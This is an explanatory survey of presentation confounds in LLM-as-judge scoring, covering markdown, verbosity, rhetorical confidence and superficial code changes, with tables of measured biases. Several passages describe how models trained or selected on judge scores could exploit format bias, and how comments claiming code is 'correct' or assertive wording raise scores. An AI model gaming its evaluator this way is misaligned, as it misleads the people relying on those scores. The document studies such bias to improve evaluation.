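# Presentation confounds in LLM-as-judge scoring

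## How presentation can distort an LLM judge's score

A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns from a large amount of text and then writes in reply to instructions. Developers can check its answer to an arithmetic problem against an answer key, but nobody can write a key for a referee report or a piece of advice, and human graders are slow and expensive. So developers often give the grading to an LLM judge, a language model prompted to score an output or choose the better of two. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave the practice its name. It found that GPT-4, an OpenAI model, matched human preferences between chatbot answers more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another.

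In single scoring, the judge reads one output and returns a number. Under a typical prompt, given in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), the judge must return an integer from 0 to 100 and consider whether the response is helpful, accurate, clear and complete. In pairwise comparison, the judge reads a question with two answers and names the better one or declares a tie. Zheng and colleagues point out that both methods have drawbacks. The number of pairs grows quickly as systems are added (twenty systems make 190 pairs). Single scoring avoids that problem, but it can miss small differences between two answers, and its absolute scores may shift when the judge model changes.

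Benchmarks such as MT-Bench and AlpacaEval use LLM judges to rank chatbots. Developers also use judge scores as rewards in training, as Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Justice or Prejudice?*, so a model may learn to produce whatever the judge scores highly. Researchers use judges to compare pipelines, which are different arrangements of models, prompts and steps for doing the same job. According to *CyclicJudge* (2026), competitive models on current leaderboards routinely differ by less than half a point, so even a modest judging error could change their ranking.

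### From style bias to confound

The substance of an output is what it claims, finds or argues, apart from how its author laid it out or worded it. Presentation covers the rest: layout, length, tone, wording and structure, including speaker labels and rounds where the output is a dialogue. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, turn this into notation for their study of machine-generated research ideas. They write an idea as a pair $\langle S, T \rangle$, with $S$ for substance and $T$ for presentation. A style-only change replaces $T$ with some other presentation $T_p$ and leaves $S$ alone, and the quantity of interest is the shift in the judge's score:

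$$\Delta_p = J(\langle S, T_p \rangle) - J(\langle S, T \rangle)$$

For a judge that scores only substance, $\Delta_p$ should stay close to zero. A systematic shift in one direction is style bias, a judge's preference for one presentation when the substance is equal. The next section reports the size of this bias for markdown formatting. Position bias is a preference for an answer because of its place in the prompt, such as first rather than second. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour text it generated.

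Style bias varies a good deal from judge to judge. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, tested fifteen judges and found a strong preference for elaborate answers in cheap models and none in frontier ones. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, found a small opposite effect under single scoring, where padding the answers lowered one GPT-4o judge's average score from 9.12 to 8.78 out of 10. But they had started with the answers that this judge scored highest, so padding had little room to raise the scores.

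A judge's bias toward a presentation feature distorts a comparison when some systems use that feature more than others. Suppose a judge adds three points to any output with headings. If every system always uses headings, all scores rise by three and the gaps between systems stay the same. If each system uses headings in a random half of its outputs, the bonus adds noise, which shrinks as the number of outputs grows. But if one system always uses headings and its rival never does, the bonus shifts the gap between them by the full three points, and a larger sample only makes the wrong gap look more certain.

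That last situation is a presentation confound, in which the systems being compared differ in presentation and the effect on the score is mistaken for a difference in substance. It requires both a judge with a style bias and systems that present their answers differently. Xu and colleagues prove that in pairwise judging, counting wins under a biased judge estimates quality plus a bonus for presentation, and that adding comparisons never removes the bonus. Adding judges may not help much either if they share the preference. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) reports that several judges tended to disagree with the human vote on the same comparisons, and that a majority vote of five judges did no better than the best single judge.

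Rodrigues (2026), in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, documents a real case with the same structure, though the feature at fault was quotation, which is closely related to presentation. Teams of three AI agents (language models with assigned roles) planned a trip, and the experimenter had given the booking agent a wrong destination. In one condition the agents exchanged no messages, and in another every agent received its teammates' full outputs. A judge that flagged any statement contradicting the facts gave an error rate of 0.289 without messages and 0.554 with them, so errors appeared to be spreading through the team.

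Most of the teammates were only reporting what the booking agent had claimed. Three other LLM judges then labelled each fact as asserted or attributed to someone else. For asserted errors, the effect of sharing messages was −0.021 (95% interval −0.046 to +0.004), which gives no sign of an increase. Counting quotations as errors distorted the original comparison because the two conditions produced different numbers of them. The evidence is limited to one experimental setup and ten trials with shared outputs, and human checks of the labels are still pending. In later trials, the sign of the effect depended on whether one judge or both had to call a statement an error.

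Measuring a judge's error rate once and correcting every score by it does not solve the problem, because the error rate can differ between the models being judged. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, examined this correction on questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Fiedler measures a judge's accuracy with Youden's $J$, the share of correct answers it accepts plus the share of wrong answers it rejects, minus one; a perfect judge has $J = 1$ and a coin toss has $J = 0$. On biology questions, one judge had a $J$ of 0.38 on answers from one model and 0.09 on answers from another. Applying a single correction to both models could give a confident estimate of the difference between them that has the wrong sign. Such a gap in $J$ may have causes other than presentation, but a form of writing that only one model uses is an obvious candidate.

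### A worked example: two reports in two forms

In this invented example, two AI pipelines review the same draft paper. Report A is a debate transcript with speaker labels, rounds and rebuttals. It raises three distinct problems but mentions them seven times in total because the speakers repeat them. Report B is plain prose and raises four distinct problems, once each. An LLM judge scores both reports out of 10 for how well they identify the paper's problems, giving A 8 and B 6. Someone then rewrites each report in the other's form, without adding or dropping any problems, and the judge scores the new versions.

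| | As a debate transcript | As plain prose |
|---|---|---|
| Report A (three problems) | 8 (original) | 5 (rewritten) |
| Report B (four problems) | 9 (rewritten) | 6 (original) |

The rows of the table show the effect of presentation. Report A drops from 8 to 5 when it loses its debate form, and report B rises from 6 to 9 when it gains one, so the debate form adds 3 points. The columns show the effect of substance. B scores 1 point higher than A when both are debates (9 to 8) and when both are prose (6 to 5). Comparing the original reports, 8 against 6, mixes the two effects. A leads by 2 points because its form adds 3 and its weaker substance subtracts 1. Anyone who saw only the original reports would keep A's pipeline, even though it found fewer problems.

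This arrangement, in which every substance appears in every presentation, is called a crossed design, and it is the basic test for a presentation confound. The two original scores can't separate substance from form because they fit several explanations equally well. A could be better by 2 points while form has no effect, or the reports could be equally good while the debate form adds 2. The scores also fit the true account in the example, in which B is better by 1 and the debate form adds 3, and anything in between.

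Xu and colleagues give the general argument for pairwise judging. In their model the probability that the judge prefers output $a$ to output $b$ depends on

$$\theta_a - \theta_b + c\,(x_a - x_b)$$

where $\theta$ is an output's quality, $x$ marks its presentation (1 for elaborate, 0 for terse, say) and $c$ is the strength of the judge's style bias. (A further term for position bias does not affect the argument.) Now take any number $\delta$, add $\delta x$ to every output's quality and subtract $\delta$ from $c$. The changes cancel and every predicted probability stays the same. So as long as each output exists in only one presentation, no set of comparisons can separate quality from bias, and any statistical correction has to rest on an assumption about how the two relate. The authors checked this on 48 sets of real verdicts: whatever value they gave to $c$, the best achievable fit to the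 data did not change. Showing the judge the same content at two levels of elaboration breaks the tie, because one $\theta$ then appears with two values of $x$.

The test depends on rewrites that keep the substance of the original. To study LLM reviewers, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (*Style over Substance?*, 2026) used a model to rewrite 504 conference submissions. They gave the model explicit rules about what not to change, then compared each rewrite with its original for meaning, technical vocabulary and factual consistency.

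Rewriting can also introduce unintended changes. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) observed in *RATE* that GPT-4o almost always corrects typos while it rewrites, even when the instruction is to change only the sentiment. A judge that gives higher scores to clean text will then favor the rewrite because of the corrected typos. Their remedy is to rewrite twice. In the example, this means turning report A into prose and then back into a debate, and scoring that version instead of the original, so that every text in the table has been through the rewriter. The method assumes that the unintended changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the score simply adds to the effect of the form.

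### When the two effects interact

In the invented numbers, the debate form adds 3 points to both reports' scores. If report B had scored 7 as a debate instead of 9, the debate form would add 3 points to A's score but only 1 to B's. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the size of one effect depends on the level of the other factor. Report A would then win 8 to 7 when both reports are debates, but B would win 6 to 5 when both are prose. The average effect of substance would be zero, even though the reports' scores differ by a point in each form.

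An interaction of this kind could mean that the judge rewards something the debate form does for A in particular. For example, it might count repeated mentions as separate findings, and A's speakers repeat themselves a lot. But more mundane explanations need to be ruled out first. The rewriter may have dropped one of B's four problems when turning the report into a debate. A scale that stops at 10 limits how much a report that already scores well can gain. Traces of rewriting can also produce an interaction on their own. If the judge gave one extra point to any rewritten text, the original table would show A at 6 in prose and B at 10 as a debate. The debate form would then seem to add 2 points to A's score and 4 to B's, although the average would still be 3.

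A real interaction also limits the remedies. Normalisation can remove a confound by putting all outputs into one form before the judge sees them. But with the altered numbers, B wins under a prose template and A wins under a debate template, so the choice of template would decide the result. Issue extraction, which lists the separate points each output makes and scores the list, avoids that choice only if form doesn't affect the extraction step.

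### When layout is part of quality

Clear layout can be a real merit, which is the main objection to treating its effect on scores as a distortion. A reader with ten minutes gets more from a well-organised report than from an unbroken block of text, so a judge is arguably right to score it higher. Often the judge has also been instructed to reward organisation. The scoring prompt in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* tells the judge to assess whether the response is "well-organized", and the one in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) lists "well-structured" under both logic and clarity.

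Whether the objection holds depends on what the score is meant to measure. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) sort edits by whether they change the correct verdict under a given criterion, regardless of how large the edits look. Evening out a text's tone should change the score if the criterion is tone, but not if it is whether the claims fit the evidence. In the invented example, the judge was scoring how well each report identified problems, so the 3 points for debate form were an error. Some of those points might have been deserved if the question had been which report an editor would rather read. The crossed table would still be useful in that case, because form is usually easy to change and the highest score in the table belongs to B's findings in debate form, a combination that neither pipeline produced.

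LLM judges may also favor markdown more than human readers do. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, asked two people to choose between markdown and plain-prose versions of the same content. They preferred markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of five LLM judges preferred it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs. With two annotators and 30 pairs, this is weak evidence about readers in general, but it suggests that most of these judges give formatting too much weight, even when formatting should count toward the score.

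Substance and presentation are sometimes hard to separate, and hedging is the hardest case. Macharla Vasu and colleagues treat words like "may" and "appears" as presentation, provided the claim's scope and evidence stay fixed. Chen and colleagues hold that deleting a hedge can make a claim stronger than its evidence supports, and that a judge of scientific claims should detect this. Both positions are defensible for the question each group was asking. An evaluator has to decide how to treat hedging before rewriting starts, because that decision determines which score changes count as errors.

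A judge also needs to respond to differences in substance, since one that gives every text a 7 has no style bias. Ji and colleagues give this warning about their own bias index, and they pair the index with a test of whether the judge ranks sound ideas above hollow or flawed ones. Chen and colleagues measured both stability and sensitivity in seven judges. At comparable settings, the judges kept their verdict in about 94% of cases where an edit should have made no difference, but changed it in only 32% of cases where an edit had changed how far a claim went beyond its evidence.

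## The same answer in markdown and in plain prose

Markdown is a simple notation for formatting text, in which hash signs mark headings, asterisks mark bold type and hyphens mark list items. Some chatbots use it more than others, which makes it a possible presentation confound. To measure LLM judges' preference between markdown and plain prose, Soumik gave them the same answer in both formats. A judge that scored only substance would declare a tie every time.

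The test covers 50 questions, ten each from mathematics, coding, factual questions, instruction following and creative writing. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a mid-priced Google model, wrote both versions of each answer. The judge returns A, B or tie, along with its reasoning, and Soumik computes

$$b = P(\text{prefers markdown}) - P(\text{prefers prose})$$

where each $P$ is a share of all verdicts. The result runs from −1 (always prose) to 1 (always markdown), and ties count for neither side. If a judge never declares a tie, a $b$ of 0.76 means that it chose markdown 88 times in 100.

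The markdown version initially came first in every pair, so a judge that favored the first answer would have appeared to favor markdown. Soumik then ran the same 50 pairs in the opposite order and averaged the two results. Any bonus for the first slot raises $b$ in one order and lowers it equally in the other, so it cancels. This is only part of the crossed design described earlier, because no pair sets a better answer in prose against a worse one in markdown. The test therefore measures the preference when substance is equal, but not how often that preference would lead the judge to choose a worse answer.

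| Questions | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 | Llama 3.3-70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Coding | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.40 | −0.15 |
| Factual | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Instruction following | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Creative writing | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.10 | −0.45 |
| **All questions** | **0.76** | **0.72** | **0.68** | **0.40** | **0.10** |

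Four of the five judges strongly preferred markdown overall. On mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose it in all 20 verdicts. The preference was much weaker for creative writing, where Claude had none.

GPT-4o's average of 0.10 is close to neutral because it combines a clear preference for markdown in factual answers with a preference for prose in creative ones. On a benchmark of only factual questions, its preference for markdown would be 0.40. These values are rough because each topic has only 20 verdicts, but they are a good reason to test a judge on the kind of question it will grade.

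### Whether readers share the preference

Headings and lists may help a reader more in a technical answer than in a story, so some of this preference could reflect a real advantage. Soumik's small human check suggests that most of it does not, because the annotators chose markdown 57% of the time, well below the rates of four judges. But the only two annotators were Soumik and a volunteer, and they agreed on 53% of the 30 pairs, about what chance would produce. One chose markdown 63% of the time and the other 50%. Soumik excluded another volunteer, who had picked the first answer all 30 times.

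Soumik's margin of error for the 57%, about 13 points either way, accounts for chance in those 60 verdicts but not for the possibility that other readers have different tastes. A third annotator who always chose markdown would have raised the average to 71%. That is still far below Gemini 2.5 Pro's 97%, so the check is fairly convincing for the most biased judges, but less so for Llama, at 73%.

However, the judges could declare ties, and the two annotators never did. Llama chose markdown in 73% of pairs and prose in 3%, so it chose markdown in about 96% of the pairs it didn't call a tie. Excluding ties, GPT-4o chose markdown in 57% of pairs, the same as the humans.

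The annotators also saw the markdown rendered as headings, bullets and bold type, while a language model receives the hash signs and asterisks as plain characters. If anything, this should have made markdown more attractive to the humans. Soumik does not break down the human choices by topic, so the check does not show whether readers would prefer markdown for mathematics and factual answers, where the judges preferred it most.

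### Position and length

Soumik calls style bias the dominant bias, partly because position bias was much smaller. When a judge compared two identical answers, it favoured one slot by at most 0.04. But identical answers are an easy test, since a judge can detect the match and declare a tie.

The order of the answers matters more when they differ. On 400 comparisons from MT-Bench, Gemini 2.5 Pro declared 12 ties when it saw each pair once. Soumik had it judge each pair in both orders and counted any disagreement as a tie, which raised the number of ties to 54. So roughly 42 verdicts changed because of the order or by chance.

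Verbosity bias is a preference for longer answers whatever the extra words add. It is hard to measure on ordinary answers because the longer one is often more complete as well. Soumik built two sets of pairs to separate length from completeness:

- In the 50 expansion pairs, a model lengthened an answer without adding facts. The short versions average 64 words and the long ones 178.
- In the 25 truncation pairs, Soumik cut a full answer of about 485 words to roughly 40% of its length, so the longer version really is more complete.

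The bias on expansion pairs is defined like $b$, and positive values mean a preference for the longer version. Accuracy on truncation pairs is the share of verdicts that favor the complete answer.

| Judge | Expansion bias, plain prompt | Expansion bias, step-by-step prompt | Expansion bias, combined strategy | Truncation accuracy, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 1.00 |
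| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.96 |

All five judges did well on the truncation pairs, but so would a judge that only counted words. The expansion pairs are more informative. With the plain prompt, both Gemini models and Llama preferred the longer version even though it contained no new facts, while GPT-4o and Claude were close to neutral. Claude's −0.12 means that, out of 50 verdicts, six more favored the shorter answer than the longer one, a difference too small to establish a preference for shorter answers.

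In 16 of the 50 expansion pairs, the attempt to lengthen the answer made it shorter. Soumik scores every pair by actual length, so these pairs still test for a preference for length, but the longer text in them is the original answer, which has no padding.

The paper also contradicts itself about verbosity. In its list of main claims, every judge preferred the shorter version, but in its table, three clearly preferred the longer one. The list appears to come from an earlier calculation that confused the first slot with the longer answer, so the table is more reliable.

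Claude had almost no preference for length but a style bias of 0.68, so a judge that shows no bias when tested with padded answers may still be biased by markdown formatting.

### What prompting can fix

Soumik compared the plain prompt with eight other strategies. In one, the judge scores the answers on a five-part rubric. In another, chain-of-thought prompting, the judge reasons step by step before deciding. A third runs the judge twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time. A combined strategy puts the rubric and step-by-step reasoning into one prompt and runs it with the answers in both orders. The rest include voting among several calls and giving the judge a reference answer.

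Step-by-step reasoning reduced style bias the most, from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude. At 0.60, a judge that declares no ties still picks markdown in 80 verdicts out of 100. The same prompt also increased the preference for longer answers in four of the five judges and left it unchanged in the fifth. GPT-4o's length bias rose from −0.04 to 0.26. Perhaps a judge that has to write out its analysis finds more to credit in a longer answer, but the experiment doesn't test this.

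Swapping the order of the answers changed style bias by no more than 0.06, as one would expect, since the markdown answer keeps its formatting in either position.

The combined strategy had the largest effect on agreement with human preferences. Claude's verdicts matched the human label in 58.0% of the MT-Bench comparisons with the plain prompt and 69.5% with the combined strategy. The strategy corrected 69 verdicts and made 23 correct ones wrong. Yet Claude's style bias went from 0.68 to 0.73. With 50 questions, each judged in both orders, that difference could be chance, but there is no sign that the bias fell.

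So agreement with humans and freedom from style bias are different quantities, and a strategy can improve one without the other. There are at least three reasons why this could happen:

- Most pairs in MT-Bench differ in substance, so a better reading of the answers can correct many verdicts while the preference for markdown still decides the close ones.
- Claude declared 98 ties with the plain prompt and 50 with the combined strategy. A tie counts as wrong whenever the human picked a side, so part of the gain may come from Claude making up its mind more often.
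- The human labels may contain a taste for formatting themselves. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, found strong preferences for lists, links, bold text and emojis in human evaluators as well as in GPT-4. A judge that shares those preferences would agree with people more often because of them.

The third reason doesn't fit well with Soumik's finding that two annotators only slightly preferred markdown. Human preferences probably vary with the reader and the task. Either way, high agreement on a benchmark is poor evidence that a judge ignores presentation.

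The gains in agreement also call for caution because Soumik tested 20 combinations of judge and strategy, and with that many tests a few will look significant by luck. The Holm-Bonferroni correction therefore requires stronger evidence from each result. The paper reports three results that survive the correction in some places and two in others. Its tables show that both counts are right, but for different tests. Three results survive in a regression that accounts for how hard each comparison is: the combined strategy for Claude and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and step-by-step reasoning for Claude. McNemar's test, which uses only the comparisons where one strategy was right and the other wrong, leaves the two combined-strategy results. None of these tests concerns style bias.

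Soumik recommends that evaluators either normalise the formatting before judging or tell the judge to disregard it. Both suggestions are reasonable given how large the bias is, but none of the nine strategies, as the paper describes them, does either. Soumik therefore does not measure how well normalisation would work or how much information it would lose.

There is some evidence on telling a judge to ignore a feature, but it concerns length, not markdown. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) told every judge in their study to ignore the length of the answers, yet all five of their LLM judges from 2026 still reacted to padding. They did not run the same judges without the instruction, so it may have helped somewhat, but it did not remove the effect.

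### Style against correctness

Testing how a judge weighs style against correctness requires answers that differ in content. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) studied this with Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 questions on which a judge compares each model's answer with one from GPT-4. They rewrote the prompt so that the judge also gave separate verdicts on completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness, without telling it how much each should count.

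Across the models Feuer and colleagues tested, the score for style had a correlation of 0.999 with the overall score, averaged over four judges. The correlation was 0.963 for completeness, 0.881 for correctness and 0.114 for conciseness. Style may strongly influence the overall score, but the influence could also run the other way. The judge gives all its verdicts on the same pair, so it may favour one answer overall and then rate that answer's style as better too. The criteria also overlap, as Feuer and colleagues acknowledge. A model that writes well may also get more facts right, which would raise all these correlations.

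Their second experiment is stronger because it changes the answers directly. They told GPT-4o-mini to rewrite the top-scoring model's answers in three ways while keeping every factual claim. One rewrite made the answers bland and repetitive, another compressed them as far as possible, and a third made them sarcastic. For a fourth version, the researchers themselves changed one important fact in each answer, for example by turning "always" into "never". They then measured how much of its original score the model lost.

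| Change to every answer | Loss in score |
|---|---|
| Bland and repetitive | 8% |
| One important fact wrong | 13% |
| Compressed | 63% |
| Sarcastic | 96% |

These changes differ in extent, so the numbers don't measure how the judge weighs style against truth. Sarcasm affects the whole text, while the error is in one place and may be hard to spot. Heavy compression can also remove explanation that a reader would want, even if it keeps every fact. GPT-4o-mini both rewrote the answers and judged them, and a stronger judge might have caught more of the errors. Even so, it is hard to defend a ranking in which a model loses 13% for a serious error in every answer and 63% for being brief.

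The same paper gives an example of how this can affect a model's measured progress. After preference optimisation, a stage of training in which a model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, one version of Llama 3 improved its Arena-Hard-Auto score from 18.0 to 40.8. On tests with fixed answers, its scores rose by 5.0 points for safety and 1.9 for instruction following, but fell by 1.8 for world knowledge. The comparison doesn't isolate style, because the training may have improved qualities that those tests miss. But an evaluator who used only the LLM judge would have seen a far larger improvement than the other tests support.

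Training might produce this pattern because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, changing an answer's format is usually easier than improving its quality. They studied reward models, which learn to predict the answers people prefer and then score another model's answers during its training. Biased examples gave a reward model a significant format bias even when they made up less than 1% of its training data. A model trained on its scores could then exploit that bias. So could best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

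### Superficial changes to code

Code allows a stricter test, because a program either solves the task or it doesn't. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026) took 200 beginner-level programming problems in each of five languages, with one correct and one incorrect solution per problem. They removed all comments, then made six kinds of change that didn't affect what the program did. Four inserted comments claiming that an expert wrote the code, that a beginner wrote it, that the code was correct, or that it did some other task. The fifth replaced the variable names with random letters, and the sixth added functions that the program never uses.

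The comment "correct code" had one of the largest effects. When GPT-4o judged Python programs, adding this comment raised the share of correct programs it accepted from 84.7% to 92.2%, and the share of wrong programs it accepted from 36.9% to 49.0%. These changes partly offset each other, so GPT-4o's overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 73.9% to 71.6%. But the share of all programs it accepted rose from 60.8% to 70.6%. A coding model that regularly added such comments would therefore have an acceptance rate almost ten points higher than an equally good model that didn't, and someone who checked only the judge's accuracy would hardly notice the problem.

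A comment that misdescribed the task had the opposite effect, cutting GPT-4o's accuracy on correct Java programs from 86.5% to 59.8%. The question was only whether the code did the task, and the comment had no bearing on that. A human reviewer might still fairly object to a false comment, since it could mislead the next programmer.

Leniency toward random variable names is harder to justify, because they make code more difficult to read. With names of 24 random letters, Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 48.2% of wrong Python programs instead of 36.5%. Adding one unused function had no consistent effect across judges, but Gemini 2.0 Flash became more lenient as the number of unused functions grew, and with eight it accepted 53% of the wrong programs. The eight functions made the code about five times longer, so the effect may be a form of verbosity bias.

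Moon and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias by asking the judge to write test cases before giving its verdict. In a trial with Gemini 2.0 Flash and Python, this roughly halved the average shift on wrong programs, from 8.4 points to 4.1, but on correct programs the shift fell only from 5.2 to 4.2. The judge's accuracy on the unaltered programs also dropped, from 71.6% to 66.8%. Step-by-step reasoning had a similar effect in Soumik's experiment, where it reduced the bias without removing it and made something else worse.

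### Whether newer judges lose the bias

Size alone doesn't seem to eliminate these biases. In the code experiments, the misleading comments shifted GPT-4o's accuracy by 20.8 points on average and the smaller GPT-4o-mini's by 16.1. The larger of two Llama models was also more vulnerable to those comments, though the claim that the code was correct swayed it somewhat less than it swayed the smaller one.

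In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) audited four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax M2 as judges on LLMBar, a set of comparisons in which the worse answer often has superficial appeal. Swapping the order of the answers changed the smallest Qwen3 model's verdict in 32% of cases and the MiniMax models' verdicts in 12% to 15%. A measure of bias toward answers with generic padding was 0.547 for the same Qwen3 model and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models.

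Across the eight judges, the more accurate ones had fewer position flips (correlation −0.957). But the judges come from only two families, so this may partly reflect how the two companies train their models. No MiniMax release was significantly more accurate than the one before it on any of the study's four datasets, and the latest, M2.7, still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the order changed.

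Lukassen and colleagues compared two LLM judges from 2024, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, with five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. They adapted the bias tests from *Justice or Prejudice?* by Ye, Wang and colleagues. A judge may give a different verdict when it is shown the same prompt again, so they counted only the changes beyond that background rate. Swapping the order of the answers changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 for the 2026 judges, against 37 and 21 for the two older ones. Yet GPT-4o, one of the older two, showed almost no position bias on Soumik's identical answers, which again suggests that identical answers are too easy a test.

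GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured padded answers, but all five 2026 judges marked them down. The original version of the test could not have shown this, because it padded only the worse answer, so a judge that dislikes padding would appear accurate. Lukassen and colleagues also padded the better answer, and the 2026 judges then often switched to the worse one. Some of those switches may have been fair, because the two answers were equally correct and complete, and padding could remove the better one's only advantage, its clarity. Still, anyone using a verbosity correction estimated on 2024 judges should measure it again, because it may now have the wrong sign for some judges.

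Neither study compared markdown with plain prose. Soumik ran the original experiments between April and June 2025, so the values from 0.10 to 0.76 describe models that their developers have since replaced. Xu and colleagues found that frontier judges had no preference for elaborate answers, which gives some reason to expect an improvement. But Claude Sonnet 4's results show that a judge can be nearly neutral about length and still strongly prefer markdown, so the preference for markdown needs to be tested directly. Rerunning Soumik's 50 pairs in both orders takes only 100 calls per judge.

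Progress on position bias also depends on how the developer builds the judge. Lukassen and colleagues mainly studied typed decision models, which are cheaper judges that return a probability for each allowed answer and write no text. All eight they tested had a position bias, although most are adapted from ordinary language models and two share a base model with one of the 2026 LLM judges. The LLM judges did not improve on every bias either. Rewriting an answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone swayed the 2026 judges at least as much as the older ones.

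## Rhetoric, confidence and conversational style

An answer's wording may still sway a judge after an evaluator removes the markdown. "Our method clearly outperforms the alternatives" and "our method scored somewhat higher than the alternatives we tried" could describe the same table of results, but the first sounds more certain. It is harder to keep the substance fixed when changing wording than when removing markdown, because rewording can also change the claim itself.

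Words that signal how sure a writer is can lower a judge's rating of an equally correct answer. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) attribute this finding to Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* To reward-hack a reviewer here means to gain a higher score without improving the work. Li and colleagues tested several kinds of wording on complete scientific papers.

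### The same paper in different words

The study used 120 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, with 20 from each of six bands of human reviewer ratings. Two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, each rewrote every paper twelve times, each time changing one of six features of the wording in one of two directions. Five LLM judges then reviewed the originals and the 2,880 rewrites: Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen 3.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

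The researchers told the rewriting models to keep the methods, settings, reported values and findings, but allowed them to reword captions, rearrange tables and change how the paper interpreted its results. A program then checked that citations, cross-references, figure files, code and most equations were still present, and the researchers discarded any rewrite that the model could not repair. These checks cannot detect whether a sentence claims more than it did before, so whether the content was preserved depends largely on how well the two models followed instructions. Macharla Vasu and colleagues used a stricter check that compared meaning and factual consistency.

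Each judge used two prompts. The standard prompt followed an ordinary conference rubric. The strict prompt added instructions to require concrete evidence for high ratings and not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment. The table shows the average change from the original paper's overall score, on a scale with a maximum of 10.

| Feature (positive / negative version) | Standard, positive | Standard, negative | Strict, positive | Strict, negative |
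|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty claims (assertive / cautious) | +0.13 | −0.34 | +0.24 | −0.37 |
| Comparisons with other methods (emphasised / played down) | +0.20 | −0.26 | +0.38 | −0.34 |
| Scope of the claims (broad / narrow) | +0.15 | −0.27 | +0.12 | −0.31 |
| Technical language (formal / plain) | +0.13 | +0.03 | +0.15 | +0.04 |
| Contributions (signposted / woven into the text) | +0.16 | +0.05 | +0.22 | +0.05 |
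| Vocabulary and syntax (sophisticated / simple) | +0.04 | 0.00 | −0.01 | +0.01 |

Sophisticated vocabulary made almost no difference to scores. The features in the top three rows all concern how strongly a paper presents its own merits. For each of them, the two versions' scores differed by 0.42 to 0.47 points under the standard prompt. For novelty and scope, most of that gap comes from a penalty on the cautious version, with a 95% interval of −0.42 to −0.26 for novelty.

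Half a point can matter when many papers score near the threshold. Li and colleagues count a score of 6 or more as a weak accept. Emphasising comparisons instead of playing them down raised the share of weak accepts by 13 percentage points. Doing the same for novelty raised it by 12 points, and for scope by 9. A research pipeline that writes cautiously would therefore tend to lose to an equally good one that writes boldly.

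The strict prompt made the judges harsher but no less sensitive to wording. It lowered the average score of the rewrites from 6.30 to 4.93, yet the gap for comparisons grew from 0.46 to 0.72. Lukassen and colleagues similarly found that judges still reacted to padding after being told to ignore it.

Rewriting in both directions was important because rewriting itself affects some judges' scores. Claude Sonnet 5 scored rewrites about 0.2 points lower than the originals on average. With GPT-5.5 as the rewriter and the standard prompt, its scores fell by 0.15 points for assertive novelty claims and 0.47 for cautious ones. An experiment with only assertive rewrites would have suggested that Sonnet 5 penalizes assertive writing, even though it scored assertive rewrites higher than cautious ones.

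The size of the effect also depends on which model rewrites the papers. Under the standard prompt, the gap for comparisons was 0.63 with Opus 4.8 and 0.30 with GPT-5.5. Opus may have shifted the emphasis further, or it may have altered what some papers claimed, and the automatic checks can't distinguish these explanations. The table therefore measures the effect of particular rewrites, and another model's rewrites might have a larger or smaller effect.

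Papers that a judge had first scored between 1 and 3 gained 1.05 points on average when the rewrite emphasised comparisons, while papers first scored between 8 and 10 lost 0.19. This difference does not show that confident wording helps weak papers more, because most versions received only one review from each judge under each prompt. An unusually low first score tends to rise on a second reading whatever has changed (regression to the mean), and scores near either end of the scale have little room to move further out. When Li and colleagues grouped the papers by human rating instead, they found no consistent trend.

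### Conversations that sound like a chatbot

In a conversation, wording also conveys who is speaking. In *Style over Substance: LLM-as-a-Judge Fails to Evaluate Multi-Party Social Dialogue* (ICLR 2026), Samanta, Shohan and colleagues tested whether LLM judges can evaluate talk among several characters with distinct personalities and open-ended aims. They reported a negative result. The judges, which included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Flash, agreed with human judgments at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.11 to 0.17.

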